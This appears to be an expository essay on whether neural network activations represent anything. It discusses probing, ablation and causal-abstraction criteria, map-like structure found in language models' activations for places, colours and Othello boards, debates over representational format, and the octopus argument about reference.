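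One reader of the dialogue rejected the appeal to selection altogether, holding that mistaking a cow for a horse is an error because it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch will reveal. The reader also wanted perceptions to be right or wrong even when they made no difference to our ancestors' survival, as when someone tells a star from a comet. A selection theorist can reply to the comet example by counting a person's own learning as a kind of selection. The appeal to predictions has a further difficulty, because predictions have content too. Something must make a prediction one of a horse's coat and not of "a horse's coat, or a cow's at night".

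### Harding's three criteria

Harding does not try to choose between these theories. Instead, Harding takes three conditions that many of them share and turns each into an experiment:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

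The experiment for information trains a probe to read the property from the activations and tries it on new inputs. A probe's success puts a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we know h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction error, measured in the same units, is never smaller than H(Z | h), apart from chance variation in the test sample. A small error therefore guarantees a lot of information.

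The probe also has to be simple. Activations preserve most of what is in the input, so a powerful enough probe can extract almost any property of the input from them. As a control, researchers can give words random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict those. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can learn them only by memorising. If it predicts them well, then accurate prediction of the real property shows little about how the model organises information.

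To test for use, the experimenter removes the information from the activation, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, so a single probe isn't enough to show that the information is gone. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might plausibly read the property, and the edit should make all of these probes less certain about it.

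It is hard to remove one kind of information from a model's internal state without disturbing others. BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose an experimenter removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the model no longer prefers either verb. The model may have been using the number of the nouns, but the edit may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, and that alone could explain the result. The experimenter therefore needs to probe for other properties too and check that the edit barely changes those readings.

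To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the activation instead of removing information from it. In the "waltzes" example, the experimenter changes the activation until the part-of-speech probes read "noun", while keeping the readings of probes for other properties the same. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the probability doesn't change, the mistake probably came from somewhere else.

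However, the edit in this test may simply push the model towards answering "grammatical". An experimenter could check by making the same edit while the model judges a sentence that is ungrammatical for another reason, such as "John danced waltzes the across room". If the model accepts this sentence too, the edit changed the verdict without correcting the part of speech.

The test also relies on a standard from outside the activation. The experimenter has to know that "waltzes" is a noun here and that the sentence should count as grammatical. Harding includes the standard in the description of the task, as a measure of how good each output is. This is reasonable for BERT because it had extra training on judging sentences. Harding acknowledges that it is less clear what sets the standard when a model goes through several kinds of training or picks up a new task from examples in a prompt.

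### Information that a model carries but does not use

A state can meet the criterion of information but fail the criterion of use. Suppose a hotel chain has a language model that sorts guests' emails into complaints and other messages with 90 per cent accuracy. Half the guests write British English and half write American English. A researcher trains a simple probe on one layer's activations for 100,000 emails, and it identifies the variety of English in 95 per cent of new emails. The same kind of probe trained on random labels does barely better than guessing, even on its training emails.

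Before anyone looks at the activation, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which variety an email uses. If the probe always gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 95 per cent of the time, its average error is

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The activations therefore carry at least about 0.71 bits of information about the variety of English, and they pass the test for information.

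The researcher then edits the activations until new probes do no better than chance at identifying which variety an email uses. The model still sorts 90 per cent of the emails correctly and puts almost every email in the same category as before, so the state fails the test for use.

This result applies only to sorting emails. If the model continued an email instead, information about the variety of English would help it choose between "colour" and "color". The same activations might then pass the test for use, because Harding's criteria determine whether a state represents a property for a particular task.

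An unchanged score can also be misleading, because the edit may have removed the information only in a form that simple probes can read. Harding discusses a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the directions it relies on. Its inventors found that a more complex probe could still recover the property afterwards. A model may also have back-up mechanisms that restore the information in a later layer. The researcher can check for both by training more complex probes on the edited activations and by looking for the property in later layers.

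The researcher would need to compare any drop in accuracy with the drop from a random edit of the same size, because any large enough edit damages a network. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 72 per cent when the researcher removes the information about whether a guest is asking for money back, but only to 89 per cent after the random edit. The model then seems to be using that information to recognise complaints.

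### Information, usability and use

Whether the hotel's model represents the variety of English depends partly on what we mean by "represent". Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish three concepts of representation, which they call levels.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | Variety of English in the hotel's model |
|---|---|---|
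| 1. Information | It carries information about something. | Yes |
| 2. Usable | The information is relevant to the system's goals, in a form the system could use, or both. | Easy to read, but irrelevant to sorting |
| 3. Used | It has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. | Not for sorting |

Information can also be useful without being in an easily readable format. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which objects are in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing before a simple readout could identify those objects.

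What counts as an error depends on the level. Suppose somebody puts on glasses that flip the view from left to right and then reaches to the wrong side of a cup. Their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as it would without the glasses, so there is no mistake at Level 1. At Level 2, a researcher can identify mistakes by assuming what a state is for. If a brain region responds to electrical outlets as it does to faces, then at Level 1 it can correctly represent "face or outlet". But if its function is to help recognise people, its response to an outlet is an error. At Level 3, a researcher looks for the state that caused a particular mistake. That state may turn out to carry reliable information about the world that later processing misuses, as seems to happen with the glasses.

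Baker and colleagues insist that the higher levels aren't more correct than the lower ones, and that a state at one level need not meet the conditions of the level below. When a mouse imagines a route it has never taken, for example, its brain state may be useful for planning without carrying information about anything in its present surroundings. Level 3 leaves out some states that matter for learning. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound may not be able to use it yet, but the memory will become useful as they learn the language.

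Some disagreements about what networks represent are less serious than they appear. One researcher may say that a layer represents an email's variety of English because a probe can read it from the layer, while another denies this because the model doesn't use that information. They may still agree about every experimental result. But only the second researcher's sense of "represents" can help explain why the model sorted an email wrongly, because a state can't have caused the error unless it affected the sorting.

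### Matching a network to an algorithm

Harding's experiments examine one property at a time, but a researcher may want to know whether a network follows a whole procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a way to find out. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its steps correspond to parts of the network in such a way that matching changes have matching effects:

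translation of (the network's run after a change) = the algorithm's run after the matching change

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or unmatched. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get the answer "yes", because both pairs match. A diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one also get "yes", because neither pair matches. A diamond with a square and two smiling faces get "no". If the four pictures are A₁ to A₄, a simple algorithm for the task is

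B₁ = whether A₁ and A₂ match

B₂ = whether A₃ and A₄ match

C = whether B₁ and B₂ are the same

Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network that carries out this algorithm. If the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two pictures, two units in its first layer compute

u = f(x₁ − x₂) and v = f(x₂ − x₁)

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. If the pictures match, u and v are both zero. Otherwise, one of them is positive. So u and v together play the part of B₁, although neither does so alone.

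An experimenter can test this by showing the network a diamond, a square and two smiling faces, and then setting u and v to the values they would have for two diamonds. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". The algorithm is an exact abstraction if every such swap gives the result the algorithm predicts.

The steps of the algorithm are harder to find in networks that learn the task by training. Geiger and colleagues report that no group of units in one trained network corresponded to a step. The steps appeared once they rotated the space of activations, which means describing each activation along new axes that each combine several of the original units.

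They argue that such a match can meet Harding's criteria. Suppose the second pair of pictures shows faces. B₂ carries information about whether the faces match, and the algorithm uses B₂ to reach its answer. If an experimenter sets B₂ to "no match" when the faces do match, both B₂ and the answer are wrong. The part of the network that plays the role of B₂ can then inherit its content. The argument depends on the inputs already standing for pictures and the output for an answer, so it explains the content of the states between them but not where content originally comes from.

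The disjunction problem returns when a network fits an algorithm imperfectly. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except for one pair of non-matching faces, which puts it in B₂, the state it normally enters for matching faces, and leads to a wrong answer. The natural interpretation is that the network misrepresents the faces as matching. A more complicated algorithm, in which B₂ means "the faces match, or they are this particular pair", fits the network perfectly, and if the network is following that algorithm, B₂ was correct.

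Geiger and colleagues recognise this and conclude that misrepresentation depends on being able to prefer a simpler algorithm to a more exact one. They suggest that we might prefer the simpler one because it predicts more, or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and pushes the network towards the simpler algorithm. For most networks, that push would most obviously come from training, so the second reason looks much like an appeal to selection.

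The method also depends on which translations researchers allow. Suppose a circuit has one part that computes B₁ and another that computes the final answer C directly from all four pictures. No part computes B₂. But B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and C are the same, so a translation that calculates B₂ from the other two still makes the algorithm fit the circuit. To change B₂, an experimenter would have to rewire the circuit instead of setting a value in it. This circuit hardly seems to represent whether the faces match on its way to an answer. Much of the work on language models allows only linear translations, such as rotations. This would rule out the circuit, but it could also miss real representations, since some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a non-linear way.

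### Whether a causal explanation is enough

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, who think that AI has its own concept of representation, would question whether results like these concern representation in the cognitive scientist's sense. The differences that Sprevak and Fallon see between the two concepts include semantic content, use and the ability to misrepresent. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020), however, relates neuroscientists' concept of representation to the one in deep learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that the word sometimes shifts from its engineering sense to a philosophical one, especially in claims that different AI models are converging on the same representation of reality.

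Researchers could test Poth and Schuster's view by replacing "representation" with "activation" in particular explanations. "The representation at layer 12 is a list of 4,096 numbers" keeps its meaning after the change, but "The model rejected the sentence because it represented 'waltzes' as a verb" loses the part that explains the mistake. If correcting activations regularly repairs such mistakes, some AI research needs the stronger concept, whatever most researchers mean by the word. If it rarely does, there is less reason to think that the two fields are studying the same thing.

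John Krakauer and William Ramsey raise a different objection to neuroscience, arguing that scientists can explain and predict just as much by calling a state a "causal mediator", a link through which one thing affects another. They want a higher standard of evidence before anyone calls a state a representation. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think it is too early to be so strict, because scientists don't yet know which properties of the brain will turn out to explain cognition.

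Krakauer and Ramsey's objection applies to language models. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This shows that a state links plural subjects to plural verbs, but not that the state is about anything. Millière and Buckner accept that tests of information and use can't distinguish a representation from a causal mediator, because only a representation can be wrong.

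They think that telling a representation from a causal mediator requires a theory of what the state has the function of representing, which typically appeals to a history of selection. Given such a theory, errors can provide further evidence. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe reads "plural" from its activation. If changing the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, they count this as evidence, though not proof, that the model had misrepresented the subject. Without the theory, the experiment could not settle the matter, because a defender of causal mediators would expect the same result, since the state was in the condition that normally produces plural verbs and changing it changed the verb.

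Evidence from a wider range of tasks would better separate the two explanations. If the state represents the subject as plural, changing it should affect everything that depends on the subject's number. The model should also switch from "they" to "it", choose a singular verb when translating into Spanish, and answer "one" when asked whether the sentence is about one thing or several. If the state only makes plural verbs more likely in English, most of these other behaviours should stay the same. Zina Ward uses a similar idea to distinguish commands from mere triggers. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise it, a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if the way it brings about its outcome isn't tied to one specific behaviour.

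Someone who prefers to call the state a causal mediator could list each of these effects as a separate link. That would be reasonable for two or three effects that researchers already knew about. It would be less convincing if the hypothesis that the state means "plural subject" correctly predicted its effects on many untried tasks. Each experiment would then add an entry to the list, and the entries would have nothing in common except that they suit a plural subject.

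Researchers could look for evidence of a state's function by training one model on ordinary English and another on English altered so that nothing the model has to predict, including verbs and pronouns, depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. If only the first model develops a state that tracks the subject's number, training probably produced that state because it tracks number. Researchers would then have a reason to call the state wrong when it doesn't match the subject.

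A stricter standard would require the system itself to register the error. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, reserves one demanding sense of representation for states whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, and not only to an outside observer. The sentence "The old man the boats" might provide a test, because "man" looks like a noun until the rest of the sentence shows that it is a verb meaning "to crew". Researchers could use probes to see whether a model's activations first encode "man" as a noun and then, at later words, as a verb. They could then block the change and see whether the model misunderstands the sentence. If it does, the model had been correcting its own error, and the standard for calling it an error would not have come only from the researchers.

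## Map-like structure in neural network activations

The probes and interventions in the last section mostly tested for one property at a time, such as whether a subject is plural. Much of what a map shows is how places are related. The cross is left of the square on the map because the cathedral it marks is west of the Alcázar, which the square marks. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models, whose activations for city names can correspond to the cities' latitudes and longitudes. They disagree about whether a model with this pattern represents where the cities are, or only how people write about them.

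### Relations that match

A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among vehicles match relations among the things represented. Let S be a relation among things in the world, R a relation among vehicles, and f a function that assigns a vehicle to each thing. Then f is a homomorphism if, for all things x and y,

S(x, y) ⇒ R(f(x), f(y))

It is an isomorphism if it also pairs the things with the vehicles one to one, with none left over, and the match holds in both directions:

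S(x, y) ⇔ R(f(x), f(y))

In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley illustrates the difference between isomorphism and homomorphism with a thermometer whose liquid rises from 0 to 100 cm as the temperature goes from 0 to 100 °C, but only in steps of 1 cm. The thermometer has 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, so an isomorphism is impossible. A homomorphism is still possible because the column is never taller at a lower temperature. Temperatures of 20.2 °C and 20.4 °C may share a column height, which just means that the thermometer has limited resolution.

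The standard example in the brain is the place cells of the hippocampus. The closer two spots are, the more the cells for those spots activate together. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, describes how an animal could use this relationship to plan. While the animal stands still, activity runs through chains of place cells that correspond to possible routes. Suppose a rat at A wants food at D, and one chain runs from A to D through B, while another runs through E, F and G. If the rat's brain picks the shorter chain, the rat takes the shorter route.

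On Shea's account, when the cell for A activates the cell for B, this represents that A is near B. The representation can be wrong. If somebody has blocked the passage from B to D since the rat last used it, the cell for B may still activate the cell for D, and the rat will set off on a route that no longer exists. Planning usually works because the relations between cells match those between places, and it sometimes fails because of mismatches like this one.

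### Why a match is easy to find

Bertrand Russell had held that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things that have it. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure you like, so having a particular structure is nearly trivial.

Ten towns can be paired with ten coats in any order. If we then say that one coat "outranks" another whenever its town is north of the other's town, the pairing is an isomorphism by definition. We can define a matching relation among the coats for every other relation among the towns in the same way. So someone who says that the coats share the structure of the region, without saying which relations among the coats they mean, has told us only that there are at least ten coats.

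Maley gives a similar example in which 0 °C corresponds to a height of 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. Even this scrambled thermometer preserves structure if the heights are given a made-up ordering. Maley therefore requires the relations to be natural ones, such as being taller or warmer. This excludes the scrambled thermometer, but Maley accepts that correspondences are still fairly easy to find.

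They are especially cheap in a large network, even if we allow only a natural relation such as "further along this direction". Suppose a researcher has the activations h₁ to h₁₀₀₀ for 1,000 places, each a list of 4,096 numbers, and looks for weights w such that

w·hᵢ = latitude of place i

for every place. This gives 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless some of the activations are exact combinations of others, the equations have a solution whatever numbers stand on the right. If H is the table with one activation in each row and y is the list of latitudes, one solution is

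w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

Another probe can fit the longitudes in the same way. The researcher could give Toledo coordinates in the Pacific and Tokyo coordinates in Spain, shuffle the other 998 places, and still find probes that reproduce the shuffled map perfectly.

A probe can be flexible enough to fit even shuffled latitudes, so a perfect fit to the training places doesn't show that the activations encode latitude. Researchers have to test the probe on places left out of training. A probe trained on real latitudes may still do well there, but one trained on shuffled latitudes will fail, because a new place's shuffled latitude is unrelated to its activations. This flexibility is also why researchers run the control with random labels.

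### Colours, places and discs

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2024, and the models in them are now several generations old. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares language models' activations for colour words with how the colours look. It uses the 18 most common terms from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. Each term has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. Each term also has an activation vector from each of three models trained only on text, and this vector is an average over sentences such as "the skirt is red".

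Terms for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. At the best layer of BERT, the rank correlation between vector similarity and colour similarity was 0.24. This means, roughly, that of two pairs of colours, the more similar pair also had the more similar vectors 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. The match owes little to anything specific to BERT, since fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, reached 0.23. A linear map from vectors to colours scored 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for fastText, after subtracting the scores on shuffled colours.

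Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used far more data. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude, longitude and year of death, and scored them on names they had held out, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

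A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Linear probes on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.911 for places and 0.835 for years of death. More flexible, non-linear probes scored barely higher. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the linear score was only 0.359. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had the "basic ingredients of a world model".

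*Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a network trained to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game in which researchers can calculate the correct state exactly. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any line of enemy discs that it encloses. The network saw only lists of moves such as "A4", with no board and no rules. Using probes, the researchers could read from its activations which discs lay on which squares. When they edited an activation as if to flip one disc, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

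Those probes had to be non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes also work if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since applied new probing methods to several other language models.

Othello is the clearest case in which the match between activations and a board affects a network's output, because whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, and editing the board state encoded in the activations changes the moves the network predicts. It is less clear what the activations are about. A computer generated the games in the main training set by picking legal moves at random, so nobody had played them on a real board. The activations match a state of play defined by the rules, and that state may be all the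 network represents.

A neural network can give good directions without having learned an accurate map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always chose legal turns and usually found a route to the destination. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it included streets that do not exist, some of them at impossible angles or passing over other streets.

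They also compared different routes to the same corner. A driver with a coherent map has the same options there whichever route the taxi took, but the models often treated the routes differently. Models trained on efficient routes also performed badly when the researchers forced them to make detours. This study drew its map from the models' outputs, while the studies of Othello and of Llama-2 examined activations. A probe might therefore find a model's location in its activations even though the model doesn't use it consistently.

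### The shape of the world and the shape of text

Colour words such as "turquoise" and "navy" occur near certain other words in text, and these patterns partly match relations among the colours themselves. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, worries that a language model's activations may match the world only because they match text, which happens to match the world. The model would then be relying on the structure of the text, and its activations' match with real colours or cities would be a side effect.

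Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much probes can recover from text statistics alone. He reran the probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's places, replacing Llama-2's activations with fixed word vectors. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name, which ignores word order and gives two places with the same name the same vector. So he also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, one for each place, which reflect the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with.

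| | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Some of the clues have little to do with geography. The vectors for eastern place names were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors for western place names were closer to those for American universities.

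Llama-2 was clearly better, but knowing only which country each place is in is enough to get a high R². Guessing the country's average position every time would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated that a model might have a separate feature for each country, and that the probe might learn where the countries are from its training data. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of that data. The probes then tended to put places in those countries in the right direction relative to other countries, but not at the right coordinates.

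Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, and everything he tested did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This test is hard for any linear probe because longitude is circular and the probe has to extrapolate linearly to a region missing from its training data. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a stronger correlation, 0.931, when it treated longitude as circular. A model could arrange places as they are on a globe, and a linear probe could still extrapolate poorly to new continents.

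There is also some evidence that Llama-2's activations encode more than which country a place is in. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country. A new probe could still put places within a country roughly in order, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what the fixed word vectors could predict, these fell to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain some geographic information within countries that these word vectors lack, although a baseline built from better statistics of the same kind might capture it.

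Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why text has map-like statistics at all. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other. They assume that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(distance between i and j)

where C is the same function for every pair. For months, the distance is the number of months between them, so January and February go together about as often as June and July. Shifting every month along by one leaves the pattern unchanged. Word-vector methods keep the strongest patterns in such a table, and with this symmetry the patterns are waves. The two slowest waves give month m the coordinates

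(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

up to a scale, which puts the twelve months on a circle in the right order. For the 48 adjoining US states, the strongest patterns are slow waves across the country, and a linear probe can combine waves like these into approximate coordinates. Karkada and colleagues prove the result for simple word vectors and find similar shapes in large language models.

The months still form a circle even when the data on how often they occur with one another is deleted, because many other words vary with the seasons. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. It found the same pattern in the text of a single field guide and, more sharply, in the activations of a model with 123 billion parameters.

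This work supports Williams's worry, since it derives the shapes from text alone. However, the text has this structure because seasons affect what people do and write about. The model's representations of the months form a circle partly because the year is a cycle. As with the rings in a stump, this explains how the information got there but doesn't show whether anything uses it.

### Exploiting the match

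According to Williams, a structural correspondence helps give internal states their content only if the system exploits the correspondence and doing so explains its success at a task.

Relations among a system's vehicles represent a structure in the world only if the system's later processing responds to those relations. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some relation among things in the world. The shades represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The system's success must also depend on how well the relations among its vehicles match the particular structure they represent. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would catch just as many flies without the match.

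Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick provide some evidence that language models meet the first demand. They found that when a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector to the activation, which changes the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to say "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and Williams regards the result as only a hint that models respond to the relation between a country's vector and its capital's.

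The second demand depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and hardly anyone notices for a few weeks. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital, though it correctly predicts how people will finish the sentence. Williams uses the model's training to decide which standard applies. Training on next-word prediction rewards likely words, whether or not they are true. Many models then get further training, in which people rate their answers for qualities such as honesty. This rewards true answers partly because they are true, so such a model has the task of getting the capital right.

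We cannot tell from the task alone which structure a model exploits. A model that only predicts text could still work out the real capital first and then adjust its prediction for a writer who is bad at geography. Williams proposes an experiment for cases where the world and the text differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra" in ordinary text, although Canberra is the capital. Researchers could change a layer's activations so that the relations among them fit real countries and capitals more closely, and separately so that they fit the word statistics more closely. If the model exploits the real-world match, the first change should improve its performance more than the second.

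Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They used a probe to find the direction for location in two language models, then pushed the activations for cities towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams notes that they did not try the rival change, which would push the activations towards the statistics of text. They also scored the answers on whether they were true, although these models had been trained only to predict text.

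*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) examines spatial relations described in a prompt, such as "The cup is above the table." The study used 61 objects and six relations, and linear probes on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 identified the relation almost perfectly. If the model represents something like three-dimensional space, the directions for "left" and "right" should be opposite, and the direction for "above and right" should be close to the sum of those for "above" and "right".

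This was only partly true of the full activations. At layer 24, "left" was within about 15° of the exact opposite of "right", but "in front" was about 84° from the opposite of "behind", so the two were almost unrelated. "Above and right" was 67° from the sum of "above" and "right". These gaps shrank to between 5° and 8° when Tehenan and colleagues kept only the three dimensions along which the directions varied most. The map-like structure therefore describes a small part of each activation, which they selected to make that structure clear.

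Tehenan and colleagues then added these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer changed to the intended relation in 100 out of 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several words long, but that does not obviously explain the low success rate for "behind", which is one word.

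The successes do not yet show that the model uses a spatial layout, because adding the direction for "above" may only make the word "above" more likely. A stronger test would change one relation and check whether related outputs change too. For example, if the change puts the cup above the table, and the lamp is above the cup, the model's output should also put the table below the lamp. An animal can use its place cells to find a route through places it has never visited in that order, and this kind of use would distinguish a layout from a set of labels.

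### Whether the activations share one format

Even if a model exploits a structural correspondence, it may not represent things as a map does. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley argues that maps and thermometers belong to the same kind, and that "structural representation" and "analog representation" are two names for it. In a thermometer, height varies with temperature over time. In a black-and-white photograph, the grey level varies with the amount of light across the picture, so the photograph just has more dimensions. On this view, a direction for years in Llama-2 that preserved their order would be both structural and analog, if it represents years at all. Maley leaves open what makes something a representation.

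Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, accepts Maley's case for using homomorphisms but denies that the two kinds are the same. For Mallory, a representation is structural only if some process operates on the relations between vehicles. Shea makes a similar distinction using honeybees. More waggles in a bee's dance mean that nectar is further away, so similar dances have similar meanings. But no bee compares two dances, so the relation between them represents nothing, and adding dimensions to the dance would not change this.

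The difference matters for language models because a transformer does compare its vehicles. Its attention layers, which move information between tokens, compute a score for each pair of tokens:

score = (Q hᵢ)·(K hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two activations and Q and K are tables of weights. The score measures how well the two transformed vectors line up. Mallory thinks this makes transformers more expressive than older networks that squeezed a whole passage into a single vector and had no operation for comparing its parts.

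Suppose Llama-2's activations have a direction for the year of a person's death. If the model uses Dante's position along this direction to determine which century he died in, it uses a single value, as a bee uses one dance. If it compares the positions of Dante and Cleopatra to determine who died first, it uses the relation between them. Maley would classify the direction the same way in both cases, while Mallory would call only the second use structural. Mallory's distinction is more useful for finding out what a model can do with its geographical or historical information, because researchers can use it to predict which questions the model can answer.

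Mallory also thinks that one model contains several formats. The numbers that stand for tokens can be arbitrary labels, like names, while directions and the distances between activations can carry content in other ways.

Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that transformers, or at least simple ones, have at most the format of a list. He identifies a format by what a system can do with its representational vehicles and what stays the same when it does it. A bag of items has no order, a list has one order, and a tree has more structure than a list. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, many linguists have held that people need something like trees to process sentences.

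His argument starts from how they treat order. If X is a table with one row for each token, P shuffles the rows, and T is a transformer without any restriction on which tokens can influence which, then

T(PX) = P T(X)

If a transformer has no causal mask and no information about position, shuffling its input tokens only shuffles its outputs in the same way, so it cannot tell "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats". Designers therefore add information about position to each token's vector. This makes order part of the content, while the basic format remains an unordered collection of vectors.

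Models that generate text usually let each token draw only on earlier ones. This gives the tokens a genuine order, but it also means that later words can't change the activations of earlier ones. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but the activations at "fish" are the same in both sentences because the words up to that point are the same. Klein infers that the model can't build a tree in which later words determine the place of earlier ones.

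He admits that the argument is not decisive, because the activation at a later word could hold the whole tree up to that point. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. But the Othello network seems to do something similar. Its input is a plain list of moves, yet its activation after each move holds the state of the entire board, including discs the latest move flipped.

Klein could reply that carrying information about a board is different from having a board-like format. A photograph of a family tree contains the same information as the tree, but nobody can add a cousin to the photograph and have the other relations update. Flipping a disc in the network's activations is more like adding a cousin to the tree itself, because the predicted moves change to fit the new board. A similar experiment on sentences would change the activation at "giant" so that "fish" counts as a verb,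 then check whether the model's parse of the rest of the sentence changes to match.

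## Whether activations can refer to particular individuals

Suppose two women called Elena Ruiz both bake bread in Toledo and keep bees. A reporter interviews one of them and writes in an article, "Elena Ruiz, who bakes bread in Toledo, keeps bees." The reporter has never heard of the other woman, but the sentence is true of her too. A developer trains a language model on text that includes the article and nothing else about either woman. When someone who has read the article types the name, the model computes an activation that makes it likely to write about bees. The activation might be about the woman the reporter interviewed, her namesake, both of them or neither.

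A structural correspondence can't determine which of the two women the activation is about. Both stand in the same relations to Toledo, bread and bees, so a mapping that pairs the activation with the interviewed baker works just as well with her namesake in her place. Descriptions can't determine it either, because every description in the text fits both women. If the activation is about only one of them, that must be because of something outside the model, such as the reporter having talked to her.

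### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Training text contains the expressions but not what people meant by them, so they think a model has too little to go on to work out the pairs.

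They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways in the other's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the castaway describes a new coconut catapult, it can send back "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. But when a bear attacks and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what any of the words refer to and can't help.

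When Bender and Koller gave the question about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that newer models often give plausible answers, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. So anyone who thinks the octopus's messages mean nothing needs a reason other than its failure to help.

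Bender and Koller also say that the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a set of objects. But most readers of the article couldn't pick Elena Ruiz out of a row of bakers, and they can still say something true or false about her.

### What a model's words refer to

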